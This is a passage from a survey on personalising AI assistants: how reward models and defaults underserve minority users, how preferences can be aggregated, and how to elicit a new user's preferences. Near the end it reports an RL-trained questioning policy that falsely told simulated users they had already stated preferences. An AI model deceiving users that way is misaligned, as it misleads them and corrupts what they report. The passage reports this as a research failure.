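The only such user in their three datasets is a reward model. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users, and the majority matched one of them, user 8, 33% of the time. The second dataset, P-SOUPS, is also synthetic, and its users disagree so evenly that the majority matched each of them between 51% and 59% of the time. Only the third, the Reddit summaries, records human choices. Dong and colleagues used the five annotators who had judged the most summaries, and the majority matched each of them at least 81% of the time.

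The table shows the percentage of choices in Personal-LLM that each method predicted correctly. The averages give the eight users equal weight.

| Method | What it learns from | Average | User 8 | Worst-served user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained reward model | Other data only | 62 | 40 | 40 |
| Pooled reward model | Everyone's choices | 72 | 35 | 35 |
| Conditional model | Everyone's choices, labelled by user | 73 | 36 | 36 |
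| VPL | A vector inferred from the user's choices | 72 | 35 | 35 |
| Retrieval | Three similar past choices, placed in a prompt | 49 | 60 | 33 |
| Group Preference Optimization (GPO) | Meta-learning across users | 72 | 81 | 46 |
| Personalised reward model | A shared term plus a personal one | 84 | 57 | 57 |
| Individual models | Only the user's own choices | 81 | 71 | 71 |

Training on everyone's choices raised average accuracy from 62% to 72% but lowered accuracy for user 8 from 40% to 35%. Reversing every prediction the pooled model made for this user would have given 65%. A separate model trained on user 8's own choices reached 71%.

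The personalised reward model, which mixes shared and personal terms, has the best average, so a developer who looked only at averages would naturally choose it. But it predicts user 8 much worse than an individual model does. Its shared term probably affects unusual users the same way shrinkage does.

GPO and the pooled model have the same average accuracy but do poorly for different users. GPO did very well for user 8 but was correct less than 50% of the time for users 2 and 7, although the pooled model was correct 82% of the time for user 2. VPL's results were identical to the pooled model's for all eight users, as one would expect if its encoder had learned nothing.

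A system can also fail everyone when there is no clear majority. In P-SOUPS, no user counts as a minority. With the most training data, the pooled model was right 49% of the time and the personalised model 86%. The gap was much smaller for the human annotators, at 64% and 68%.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger minority, about 15% of the test data judging by the paper's averages. On one dataset, an ordinary reward model predicted 79% of the majority's choices and 31% of the minority's. GPO predicted only 34% of the minority's choices, both on that dataset and on the paper's version of Personal-LLM, so its success with user 8 may have been particular to that user.

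Zhao and colleagues then trained a specialist model for each group and a single model to imitate all the specialists. This raised accuracy for the minority from 31% to 74% and left the majority's at 79%, so most of the minority's loss of accuracy wasn't necessary to serve the majority. However, the method relies on each user's identity and past choices, and a new user has no past choices.

### New users, safety and reasoning

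Dong and colleagues also measured how quickly methods adapt to new users in Personal-LLM. The pooled model predicted 74% of these users' choices. GPO predicted 83% after 30 comparisons from each user and 85% after 100, which matched individual models trained on the full data. Increasing the number of comparisons to 300 did not improve its accuracy.

Copying the reward model of the most similar existing user worked poorly. It scored 73% when the match was based on 30 comparisons and 75% when it was based on 300. With so few existing users to choose from, the most similar one may still have been quite different from the new user. Training the pooled model further on the new user's comparisons gave 71% to 73%, slightly worse than using the pooled model unchanged.

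Thirty comparisons is far more than an assistant has at a cold start. These scores are also averages over the new users, so they could hide a newcomer like user 8.

The same study is often a reason for caution about personalisation, because Dong and colleagues report that personalising reward models lowered their scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. The tests measure whether a reward model scores a safe or correct answer above a worse one. On P-SOUPS, where the losses were largest, individual models fell from 92% to 82% on safety and from 84% to 77% on reasoning. But the pooled model, trained on the same kind of data, fell further, to 70% and 58%. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from further training on these comparisons, especially when they conflict, rather than from fitting a model to one person. After training on the Reddit summaries, the individual models lost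 nothing on either test.

### What recommender systems do to unusual people

Researchers can test how much worse a recommender serves someone with a short history by hiding part of a real user's record and seeing how the recommendations change. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) did this with film ratings in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* to find out how much personal data a service needs, a question that European privacy law raises.

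One algorithm that Biega and colleagues tested predicts a person's film ratings from those of the 30 most similar users. Its typical error, on a scale from 0.5 to 5, was 0.92 with a person's full history, 0.96 with 15 ratings and 1.06 with a single rating. These increases are small compared with the differences between users, but they warn that most people give films middling ratings, which makes any prediction look fairly accurate.

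Sorting users from lowest to highest error, separately for each amount of data, produced curves with almost the same shape. With users kept in the same order throughout, the errors scattered widely, and some individuals did much worse with less data. Suppose one user's error rises from 0.6 to 1.2 while another's falls from 1.2 to 0.6. The average and the whole distribution stay the same, but the first user's error has doubled. To find such losses, a developer has to compare each user's result before and after the change.

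It was also hard to predict who would lose. Six characteristics, including how many films people had rated and how similar they were to others, together explained at most about 10% of the variation in losses for this algorithm.

Unusual users don't always get worse recommendations overall. In *Break Out of a Pigeonhole*, Ahn and Lin (2023) ranked 5,180 film viewers by how far their mix of genres was from the average, then compared the genres each person liked with the genres that five algorithms recommended. The total mismatch was about the same for typical and atypical viewers, although it was higher for women and older users than for men and younger users.

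However, the algorithms gave atypical viewers a mix that was more varied and closer to the average than they wanted, while the errors for typical viewers tended to go the other way. Someone who watched almost nothing but documentaries, for example, would get too many comedies and thrillers. A measure of total error would not show this shift towards the average.

Noise in the data strengthens the pull toward popular items. In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Recommendation Accuracy and Popularity Bias*, Müllner, Lex and colleagues (2024) studied a privacy method that randomly removes some of the items a person liked and adds others. At one medium setting, it keeps each real item with 73% probability and adds each sampled false item with 27% probability. They compared the 20% of users with the fewest popular items in their histories to the 20% with the most.

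In one test with films, the recommendations for users with niche tastes were on average 42% more popular than the films those users had liked. Adding the noise raised this figure to 116%, while for users with mainstream tastes it rose only from 53% to 73%. Müllner and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their tests, except with one algorithm on music data. Noisier signals had a similar effect in the bell-curve example.

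In news recommendation, *Don't Waste It* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller groups of readers generally got worse results. Giving each group its own small component in the model helped the smallest groups most.

All these users had substantial histories, and the measurements concern taste. The measurements are good evidence that average accuracy can hide harm to individuals, but developers can't use them to estimate how much harm to expect when an assistant gives advice.

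### Whose views the default answers match

Researchers can also look for harm by checking whose views an assistant's default answers match. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) summarises earlier work, mostly from 2023 and 2024, that found language models answered most like people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. It also describes a 2025 test in which 19 models were asked, in 107 languages, whom to save in car crashes. Most of the models agreed only weakly with the preferences of people in each country.

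The measurement most relevant to values comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which compares 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests to a chatbot and chose between answers that expressed different values. The answers varied along two dimensions, one from traditional and religious to secular values and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy, or self-expression.

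In English, almost all the models' answers were on the secular and self-expressive side. The researchers took the lowest score any model received on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional or more concerned with security than any of the models. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

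An assistant's default can therefore differ from what most of its users want. The second dimension resembles the choice between a parent's independence and safety. A model that leans towards autonomy might recommend keeping the parent at home even if 80% of users put safety first. A separate default for each country wouldn't solve the problem, because every country had many people at both ends of both dimensions.

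Users seldom get a traditional answer by asking again. When the models answered the same request four times, at least one of the four answers was traditional only 15% of the time on average. When a prompt asked for four answers with diverse values, this rose to 60%. The models could often write a traditional answer, but didn't by default.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models' answers to 25 legal questions with those of 500 people, about half of whom judged what was reasonable and half what was ideal. The models' answers were usually within the human range, but on some questions they were far from the typical person's. For example, the median person thought it reasonable to detain an immigrant for 10 days before removal, while the median model answer was 90 days.

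Across all the questions, every family of models gave answers closer to those of men, white respondents, people aged 45 or over and graduates than to those of the corresponding other groups. These gaps were modest and rarely clear on any single question. Differences among individuals were easier to see. When asked what a city could reasonably charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, half of the people gave a figure at least \$75 from the human median, while at least half of the models' answers were exactly \$50.

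The favoured groups aren't the same in every study. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on US opinion surveys and found that they best matched people from the South and people with less formal education. These were older models, and a reward model is only one part of training, so the results don't necessarily conflict with those of Patel and colleagues. But the groups matched well and badly were largely the same across the seven models, so a developer who replaced one with another would probably have disadvantaged many of the same people.

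Telling a model who is asking may change its answers little. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a person's entire stated demographic identity moved a model's survey answers by less than 2% of their error, and the answers didn't reliably move towards the new group's views.

### Measuring the harm to each user

Low accuracy for a user doesn't by itself show harm, because the user may simply choose inconsistently. A better measure compares what user $i$ gets by default with what a system that had learned from plenty of that user's own choices would provide:

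$$h_i = A_i^{\text{own}} - A_i^{\text{default}}$$

$A$ is the percentage of the user's choices that each system predicts correctly, with $A^{\text{own}}$ for the individual models and $A^{\text{default}}$ for the pooled model. In Dong and colleagues' test, the losses from using the pooled model were 4, −2, −5, 2, 3, 16, 15 and 36 points for users 1 to 8. The average is 9 points, but users 6, 7 and 8 account for nearly all of it, and users 2 and 3 did better with the pooled model. Dong and colleagues classed only user 8 as a minority user, so a cut-off at 50% agreement misses users 6 and 7, who would also gain substantially from individual models.

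Averages hide such losses because they weight each group's loss by its share of the data. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the minority's accuracy was 47 points below the majority's, but this lowered the average by only 7 points because the minority was 15% of the data. If the minority had been 1% of the data, the same gap would have lowered the average by half a point, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

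One remedy is to give every group equal weight in the average. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a personalised reward model scored 65.2% on the PRISM ratings when each group counted equally and 65.3% when each comparison did, so the smaller groups were not noticeably worse off. However, a group's average can still hide poor results for its unusual members.

A more informative approach is to plot each user's accuracy or loss against how often that user agrees with the majority. Zhao and colleagues summarise such a plot by its slope. For the ordinary reward model on Personal-LLM, the slope was 0.77, so a user whose preferences had 10 points less support in the population could expect accuracy about 8 points lower. Their method reduced the slope to 0.42.

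Researchers should leave out a person's own vote when calculating how often that person agrees with the majority. If five people chose at random between two options, each would match the majority 69% of the time because their own vote helps to decide it. If minority users were defined as those who agree with the majority less than 50% of the time, a small panel could appear to have none even if its members had nothing in common.

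A report should also give the results for the worst-served users, such as the lowest tenth. Some users will fall in this group by chance, so it is better to identify the group using half of each user's comparisons and measure accuracy on the other half. A developer who wants to protect everyone could also limit each person's loss. Biega and colleagues found that a service would need to keep more data to meet this limit than to meet a limit on the average loss.

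Results for individuals are reliable only with enough data on each person. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 language models separately for each of 115 people who had voted on pairs of answers at Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with one common rating method and 0.04 with another, based on the same votes. A typical user had sent about 59 queries, enough for only about six votes on each model, so even people who shared the overall ranking would often have seemed to disagree with it. To find out how much of the disagreement is real, researchers could simulate users who share the overall ranking, give them the same number of votes, and see how low their correlations fall.

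## What should the first answer be, before anything has been learned?

An assistant that receives the care question from a new user can recommend the move, advise against it, or write a balanced answer, which explains how the move would make the parent safer but less independent and leaves the user to weigh the two. Suppose that advice written for a user's own values is worth 1 to that user, advice written for the opposite values is worth 0, and the balanced answer is worth 0.7 to everyone. The balanced answer contains what each reader needs, but it is worth less than 1 because it takes longer to read and makes no recommendation.

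| Answer | Worth to safety-first users (80%) | Worth to independence-first users (20%) | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the move | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommend staying at home | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Regret is the gap between what the best available answer would have been worth to a user and what the user actually got.

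### Average, worst case and regret

The most familiar rule is to choose the answer with the highest expected satisfaction. Here that means recommending the move, which scores 0.8 against 0.7 for the balanced answer. The balanced answer wins whenever it is worth more than the majority's share, so it would win if that share fell below 70%, or if the share stayed at 80% and a better balanced answer were worth 0.85.

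This rule assumes that the developer knows how common each group is and what each answer is worth to it, and that gains to some users can make up for losses to others. Setting the worth of a wrong answer at 0 may also be too high. If acting on the wrong advice leaves a user worse off than having no advice, that advice has a negative worth, $-c$, and the average for recommending the move becomes $0.8 - 0.2c$. Once $c$ exceeds 0.5, the balanced answer also has the higher expected satisfaction.

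Maximin chooses the answer with the best worst case, which is the balanced one. It doesn't require an estimate of each group's share of users, which is an advantage when the developer has no reliable prior. But it ignores the shares even when the developer knows them. If only one user in 10,000 put independence first, maximin would still choose the balanced answer. That user would gain 0.7, and each of the other 9,999 would lose 0.3.

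Maximin does even worse when some users get little value from any answer. Suppose one user in a thousand distrusts advice from software, so all three answers are worth only 0.1 to them, while a bare referral to a social worker is worth 0.2 to everybody. The worst case is then 0.1 for the balanced answer and 0.2 for the referral, so maximin selects the referral for every user.

Minimax regret avoids this by choosing the answer whose largest regret is smallest. The distrustful user could never have got more than 0.2, so their regret under the balanced answer is only 0.1. The balanced answer's largest regret is still 0.3, compared with 0.8 for the referral. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) makes the same argument about training AI agents to work with unfamiliar partners. If no strategy can succeed in a situation, that situation produces no regret, so it can't dominate the choice.

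Minimax regret still ignores how many people hold each set of values, though, so it would also give 10,000 people the balanced answer for the sake of one. Low regret also doesn't mean that the assistant has learned anything. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another. The balanced answer limits regret about the care home, but if the next question were about the parent's driving, the assistant would know just as little about this user.

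A developer can also choose a rule between the average and the worst case. If group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of users and an answer is worth $u_g$ to it, one family of rules scores the answer as

$$\Big(\sum_g s_g\,u_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes a weighted product, the Nash rule. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analyses this rule alongside the average and the worst case. As $p$ falls towards $-\infty$, only the worst-off group counts, and *Projection Optimization* (2025) proves that this end of such a family corresponds to maximin training. In the care example, recommending the move scores $0.8^{1/p}$, or 0.8 at $p = 1$ and 0.64 at $p = 0.5$. The balanced answer always scores 0.7, so it becomes the better choice when $p$ is below about 0.63. Data can't determine the right $p$, because $p$ expresses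 how much priority the worse-off should have.

### What ordinary training chooses

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons doesn't reliably follow any of these rules. Under ideal conditions it ranks answers by Borda count, which is their average chance of beating a rival. Suppose 60% of people put safety first and prefer the move, the other 40% prefer staying at home, and everyone ranks the balanced answer second. Recommending the move beats each rival 60% of the time, so it scores 0.6. The balanced answer beats the move 40% of the time and staying at home 60% of the time, so it scores 0.5. The reward model therefore ranks the move first, although the balanced answer has the higher average worth, at 0.7 against 0.6.

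The ranking would be the same if the balanced answer were worth 0.99 to everybody. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. When the population splits evenly, as in an example from Zhong and colleagues, all three answers tie, and a chance imbalance in the data may put either extreme first. Zhong and colleagues show that a developer who records which group made each comparison can learn a separate reward for each group and then find the compromise.

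The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose the pool also includes a slightly weaker version of the balanced answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. The original beats this copy every time, so its score rises to $(0.4 + 0.6 + 1)/3 \approx 0.67$. It overtakes the move, which stays at 0.6, even though nobody's values have changed. In their survey of social choice, Halpern and colleagues explain that language models make this problem likely because they produce many near-copies of the same answer. They also note that Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers, which critics say rewards blandness.

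### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF was an early attempt to build maximin into training. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first sort annotators into groups. They assign each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, retrain each reward model on its own annotators, and repeat. They then train one assistant for everyone. If $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$ and $\pi$ is the assistant's way of answering, the objective is

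$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term, with strength $\lambda$, penalises the assistant for moving far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At each step, training finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the assistant in that group's favour. The finished assistant needs no information about the user, so it can serve a new one at once.

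In the main small-scale test, the language model GPT-2 completed film reviews. The majority, who made up 80% of the preference data, wanted positive reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone, so one review could satisfy both. The care question is harder because no answer can recommend both moving and staying.

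A larger test trained Tulu2-7B, an open model, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators with opposing tastes. Averaged over three pairs of groups, the MaxMin models' answers beat the original model's about 57% of the time for each group. Ordinary training on annotators split ten to one gave 55% for the larger group and 45% for the smaller. But the MaxMin models were trained on an even split, so a fairer comparison is ordinary training on an even split, which gave 55% and 53%. With only 50 test prompts for each pair of groups, the remaining advantage could be chance.

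*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that the method works less well when the worst-off group is small. When the film-review test was repeated, results for the minority worsened as its share of the data fell, and they came near parity only when that share was about 20%, as in the original experiment. With fewer comparisons, the minority's reward model is inaccurate, so the assistant is trained on a mistaken estimate of what the group prefers. *SharedRep-RLHF* reduces this error by using everyone's comparisons to learn the features that groups have in common, much as LoRe learns its basis rewards, and reports win rates up to 20% higher.

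Neither version protects a group that contributed no annotators. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), MaxMin-RLHF and similar methods make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but parts of this work are not yet settled practice.

### Keeping track of disagreement

A developer can also postpone the choice of rule and first build a reward model that records where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this with distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, answer $a$ has a mean score $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the probability that someone prefers it to $b$ is

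$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. The model learns the spread from how consistently an answer wins. If its mean is 2 points above a rival's, it should win 98% of the time when the combined spread is 1, but only 69% when the spread is 4. An answer that sometimes loses even to much weaker rivals therefore gets a wide spread.

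The method was tested on data in which some annotators judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The text of an answer explained 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined, so the model had detected a disagreement that nobody had labelled. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, at the 1st percentile, cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

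Scoring by a low percentile is a softer form of maximin. At the 5th percentile, recommending the move scores 0 if the minority is 20% of users, so the balanced answer wins. If the minority is only 3%, recommending the move scores 1 and wins. This stops very small groups from deciding the answer, but a group's influence jumps from none to a veto once it passes the cut-off. The learned spread also includes variation caused by annotators' carelessness. The test used two sets of annotator instructions, so it doesn't show how well the method would detect a conflict like the one over care.

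*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement with a small set of reward models that vote on pairs of answers. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the share of votes for each answer matches the share of people who prefer it. For the care question, four of five equally weighted models would favour the move and one would favour staying at home.

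A few reward models can be enough to approximate how people's preferences split. If a developer could copy the preferences of $k$ people drawn at random, the mean squared error in the copies' vote would be at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 copies would typically be within 10 percentage points of the true split. Nobody can observe complete preferences in practice, so the method trains reward models one at a time, each to correct the errors of those before it. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the splits better than any single reward model that always sides with one answer could. The method needs datasets that keep several people's judgments of each pair of answers.

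Halpern and colleagues train a separate assistant for each reward model and describe how the assistants together could support each of the three forms of pluralism in Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap. The Overton form is the most useful for an unknown user. The system collects an answer from every assistant and presents the answers side by side or merges them, which produces something like the balanced answer. The reward models' votes could also help decide when balance is worthwhile. If all five models agree, the system can answer directly, and if they split three to two, it can set out both sides.

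The set is less useful for working out what else a user wants. Suppose four of five reward models favour safety over independence, and four of five favour blunt wording. The one that favours independence may or may not be the one that disfavours bluntness. Both arrangements match the population's votes, so without a record of who made which comparison, a developer can't tell whether a user who puts independence first likes bluntness. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views without losing much calibration. This protects users from views that most people would strongly reject, but it may also remove the only reward model that represents a harmless but rare set of values.

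### The price of presenting both sides

The 0.7 in the table is an assumption, and the true figure depends on how the assistant writes the answer. A vague list of pros and cons might be worth 0.4 to every user. A conditional recommendation might be worth 0.9. For example, the assistant could recommend moving the parent if the user worries more about another fall, and arranging help at home if the user worries more about losing the house. This answer is short and definite, but it works only for users who know which worry is greater.

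Each extra view makes the answer longer, and with six views instead of two, most of the text would be written for other users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for ChatGPT suggest that users care about this. In March 2026 the company reduced unnecessary caveats in one model, citing user feedback, and in May it made overly long answers less frequent in another. These changes concern presentation, but a developer who cuts caveats could easily cut the sentence needed by a user who puts independence first.

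Someone also has to decide which views to include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a developer should state whether success is defined by the judgments of the whole population, a country or a smaller group. An answer covering safety and independence would still omit the view of a user who cares most about duty. Even an answer that mentions every view can favour one through its order or wording, and Halpern and colleagues warn that answers that seem neutral may contain hidden framing biases.

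Balance is hardest when the assistant has to act. An assistant with access to the user's email and bank account can't both place the parent in a home and keep them out of it, so there is no balanced option, and maximising expected satisfaction again favours the majority. Under maximin, if random choice is allowed, the assistant would toss a coin, giving each group an expected satisfaction of 0.5. It is often better to do something both groups can use, such as shortlisting care homes and getting a quote for home care, without committing to either. OpenAI added a similar principle to its published rules in September 2025, telling its models to prefer reversible approaches and to disclose irreversible actions. The assistant could also ask the user first, if the answer is worth the delay.

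### The defaults that developers publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version acknowledges that its defaults won't suit every user, and gives predictability as a reason for having them. It ranks instructions by authority. Some rules are fixed, but users can change two kinds of default, called user-level defaults and guidelines. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, while context, background knowledge or the user's history can be enough to override a guideline. OpenAI prefers to make as many instructions as possible guidelines. Its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to this hierarchy.

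For a new user, it matters which kind of default applies. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists several defaults, including assuming an objective point of view, asking clarifying questions when necessary and not trying to change anyone's mind. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the objective point of view as a user-level default in the February 2025 version. If that default covers the care question, the first answer should be close to the balanced one. Read literally, the hierarchy would also mean that a remark about forty years in the same house wouldn't be enough to change that answer, because the user hasn't asked for a different viewpoint. The October 2025 version adds that personalisation in ChatGPT should never override anything above a guideline. These rules protect users from wrong guesses about their values, but a minority user has to know that they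 can ask for something else.

OpenAI defends this restraint in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, arguing that if its models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. However, the *Model Spec* also aims to maximise users' autonomy and avoid paternalism, which are themselves values. An answer that leaves everything to individual choice may not seem neutral to a user who wants firm guidance from tradition or family.

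For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about the rules in its *Model Spec*, found that they largely agreed with them, and changed some passages where they didn't. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) went further and trained a model on principles drawn from public input. That model showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and matched it on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer.

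In a follow-up to the 2025 survey, OpenAI asked participants to rate features that an answer might have from −10 to 10, with larger numbers for features they cared about more. Ordinary comparisons don't record how much people care. Suppose 80% of people rate a firm recommendation to move the parent at 2 and the other 20% rate it at −10. It would win a vote by four to one, but its average rating would be −0.4. A developer could use such ratings to estimate expected satisfaction directly, provided that people use the scale in similar ways and don't exaggerate to get the default they want.

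## Which questions should the assistant ask first?

The assistant can ask a new user a few questions before it answers the care question, but the user will lose patience if it asks many. This section assumes the assistant has decided to ask, and sets aside whether a reply would be worth the delay. The assistant must then choose a question, and the best second question may depend on the reply to the first.

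Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treated this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for making a series of decisions when an important fact is hidden. Here the hidden fact is the user's preference profile. Each question is an action, each reply is evidence, and Bayes' rule turns the reply into a new belief about the profile. Some preferences affect the quality of the final answer much more than others, so Boutilier's aim was to balance that quality against the time and effort the questions take. If $m$ is the profile, $y$ the final answer, $u$ its quality, $T$ the number of questions and $c$ the cost of each, a simple version of the aim is to find the questioning rule that maximises

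$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(y, m) - c\,T\big]$$

Finding the best rule exactly is rarely practical. With 15 preferences to ask about and five questions, as in the CAPE experiments, there are 360,360 possible sequences of questions. Each question had six possible replies, so there are about 2.8 billion possible conversations. Most systems therefore pick whichever question looks best next, without planning the ones after it. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) describes this one-step approach as the common substitute for solving the full problem.

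### Three rules on a small population

What "looks best" means depends on the rule. Suppose four preferences matter to the care question, and that users fall into these groups:

| Share of users | Puts independence first | Accepts more medical risk | Wants the parent to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | no | no | no |
| 10% | no | no | yes |
| 10% | no | yes | yes |
| 20% | yes | yes | yes |

The fourth preference is for blunt wording, which half of every group wants. An assistant that asks nothing and guesses the most common preference each time gets 1.4 of the four wrong on average.

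One rule is to ask at random. Another, uncertainty sampling, asks about the preference whose reply is hardest to predict. Its usual measure is entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. A third rule uses information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty that the reply would bring. Measured on the preferences the assistant hasn't asked about, it is

$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(\text{others}) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{reply}}\big[H(\text{others} \mid \text{reply})\big]$$

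| Question about | Users who say yes | Entropy of the reply (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Wrong guesses left per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 20% | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Medical risk | 30% | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.7 |
| Who decides | 40% | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| Blunt wording | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.9 |

With uncertainty sampling, the assistant asks about wording because it considers both answers equally likely, but the answer doesn't improve its guesses about the other preferences. With information gain, it asks about medical risk, and the answer also improves its guesses about independence and about who should decide. Asking at random leaves 0.8 wrong guesses on average, which is fewer than uncertainty sampling leaves in this example. Information gain here counts only what a reply reveals about the other preferences. If it also counted the preference being asked about, and replies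 were free of error, it would equal the entropy of the reply, and the assistant would ask about wording under this method too.

Setting wording aside, the best second question depends on the first reply. Users who accept more risk all want the parent to decide, so the assistant only needs to ask them about independence. None of the users who refuse the risk put independence first, so it only needs to ask them who should decide. Choosing the second question this way settles all three care preferences for every user. Asking everyone the same two questions, whichever two they are, leaves the assistant with a wrong guess for one user in ten.

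A one-step rule can miss combinations like this. *Preference Construction* (2025) instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method known from game-playing programs. The search grows a tree of candidate questions from the current belief, picks one to ask, and runs again after the user replies.

### How CAPE chooses and what it infers

CAPE, which the February 2026 preprint called PEP, separates what can be learned about people in general from what has to be learned about one user. Bose and colleagues fit a model in advance of how preferences go together, using complete profiles of other users. For each new user, CAPE keeps this model fixed and updates only the belief about that user.

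The version that did best is a set of linear regressions, one for each preference. The regression for preference $c$ predicts the user's rating $v_c$ as

$$v_c = \beta_c^{\top} z + \epsilon$$

The list $z$ holds two numbers for each of the other 14 preferences, which record whether the assistant has asked about it and the reply if it has. The weights $\beta_c$ come from the earlier profiles, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Suppose the regression for formal definitions starts at 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, then subtracts 0.7 for each point a user rates conversational tone above 3 and adds 0.7 for each point below. A user who rates conversational tone at 1 then gets a prediction of $3 + 1.4 = 4.4$ for formal definitions before the assistant has asked about them.

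Because the weights are uncertain, each prediction has a variance. The information-gain version of CAPE picks the remaining question whose reply should most reduce the total variance of the other predictions. After five replies, the system uses the regressions to predict the rest of the profile and passes the full profile to the language model GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

In one example from the common-sense questions, CAPE first asked two simulated users about conversational tone. It then asked the user who rated it 5 about humour and real-world examples, and the user who rated it 1 about formal definitions and a structured format. For each user, it found all three preferences within five questions.

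### How much five questions added

Bose and colleagues tested the system on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions, with 100 problems in each domain and 50 simulated users per problem. They held back a fifth of the problems for testing. A language model played each user, gave short replies and volunteered nothing. Another model judged how well the final answer matched the user's full profile. The table gives each method's share of the attainable gain, where 0 is an answer written without any information about the user's preferences and 100 is an answer written from the user's true profile.

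| Method | Medical | Mathematical | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask good questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Population average, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

The paper's main comparison is between CAPE and reinforcement learning, which score 81% and 69% on average. The population average is a harder baseline to beat, since it outperforms reinforcement learning in three of the four domains without using any questions. Five questions improved on that baseline by only 4 to 6 points, closing 16% to 29% of the remaining gap, so most of CAPE's performance came from the pooled prior.

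The same prior explains why the language model in the first row did poorly. Its final answer could use only what the user had said, with neutral defaults for everything else. If a user cares about three of the 15 preferences, five random questions will hit one of them on average, and will miss all three about a quarter of the time. An assistant does far better if it fills the gaps with the population average. Current models would probably ask better questions than the small model tested, Llama-3.1-8B, but five questions would still be too few to cover all 15 preferences.

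Asking questions barely helped without the learned correlations between preferences. With them, five replies to random questions closed 21% of the remaining gap, compared with 24% for adaptive questions. Choosing questions adaptively therefore saved the user about one question in six. On the judge's scale from 1 to 5, the selection rules differed by at most 0.04, about as much as repeated trials of the same rule. A developer with limited time would gain more from better data on how preferences go together than from a cleverer way of choosing questions. Bose and colleagues suspect that planning several questions ahead would also add little here, though they expect it to matter more when the assistant can ask fewer questions or the population model is weaker.

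Reinforcement learning used the same profiles but failed. Its only feedback was one score at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which of the five questions had helped. On the mathematical problems, the trained model ended up asking every user the same questions in the same order. In a variant with more talkative simulated users, it began its questions by falsely claiming that the user had already mentioned some preference, and the users went along with it. Real people would presumably object, which is one reason to distrust a questioning policy that has been used only with simulated users.

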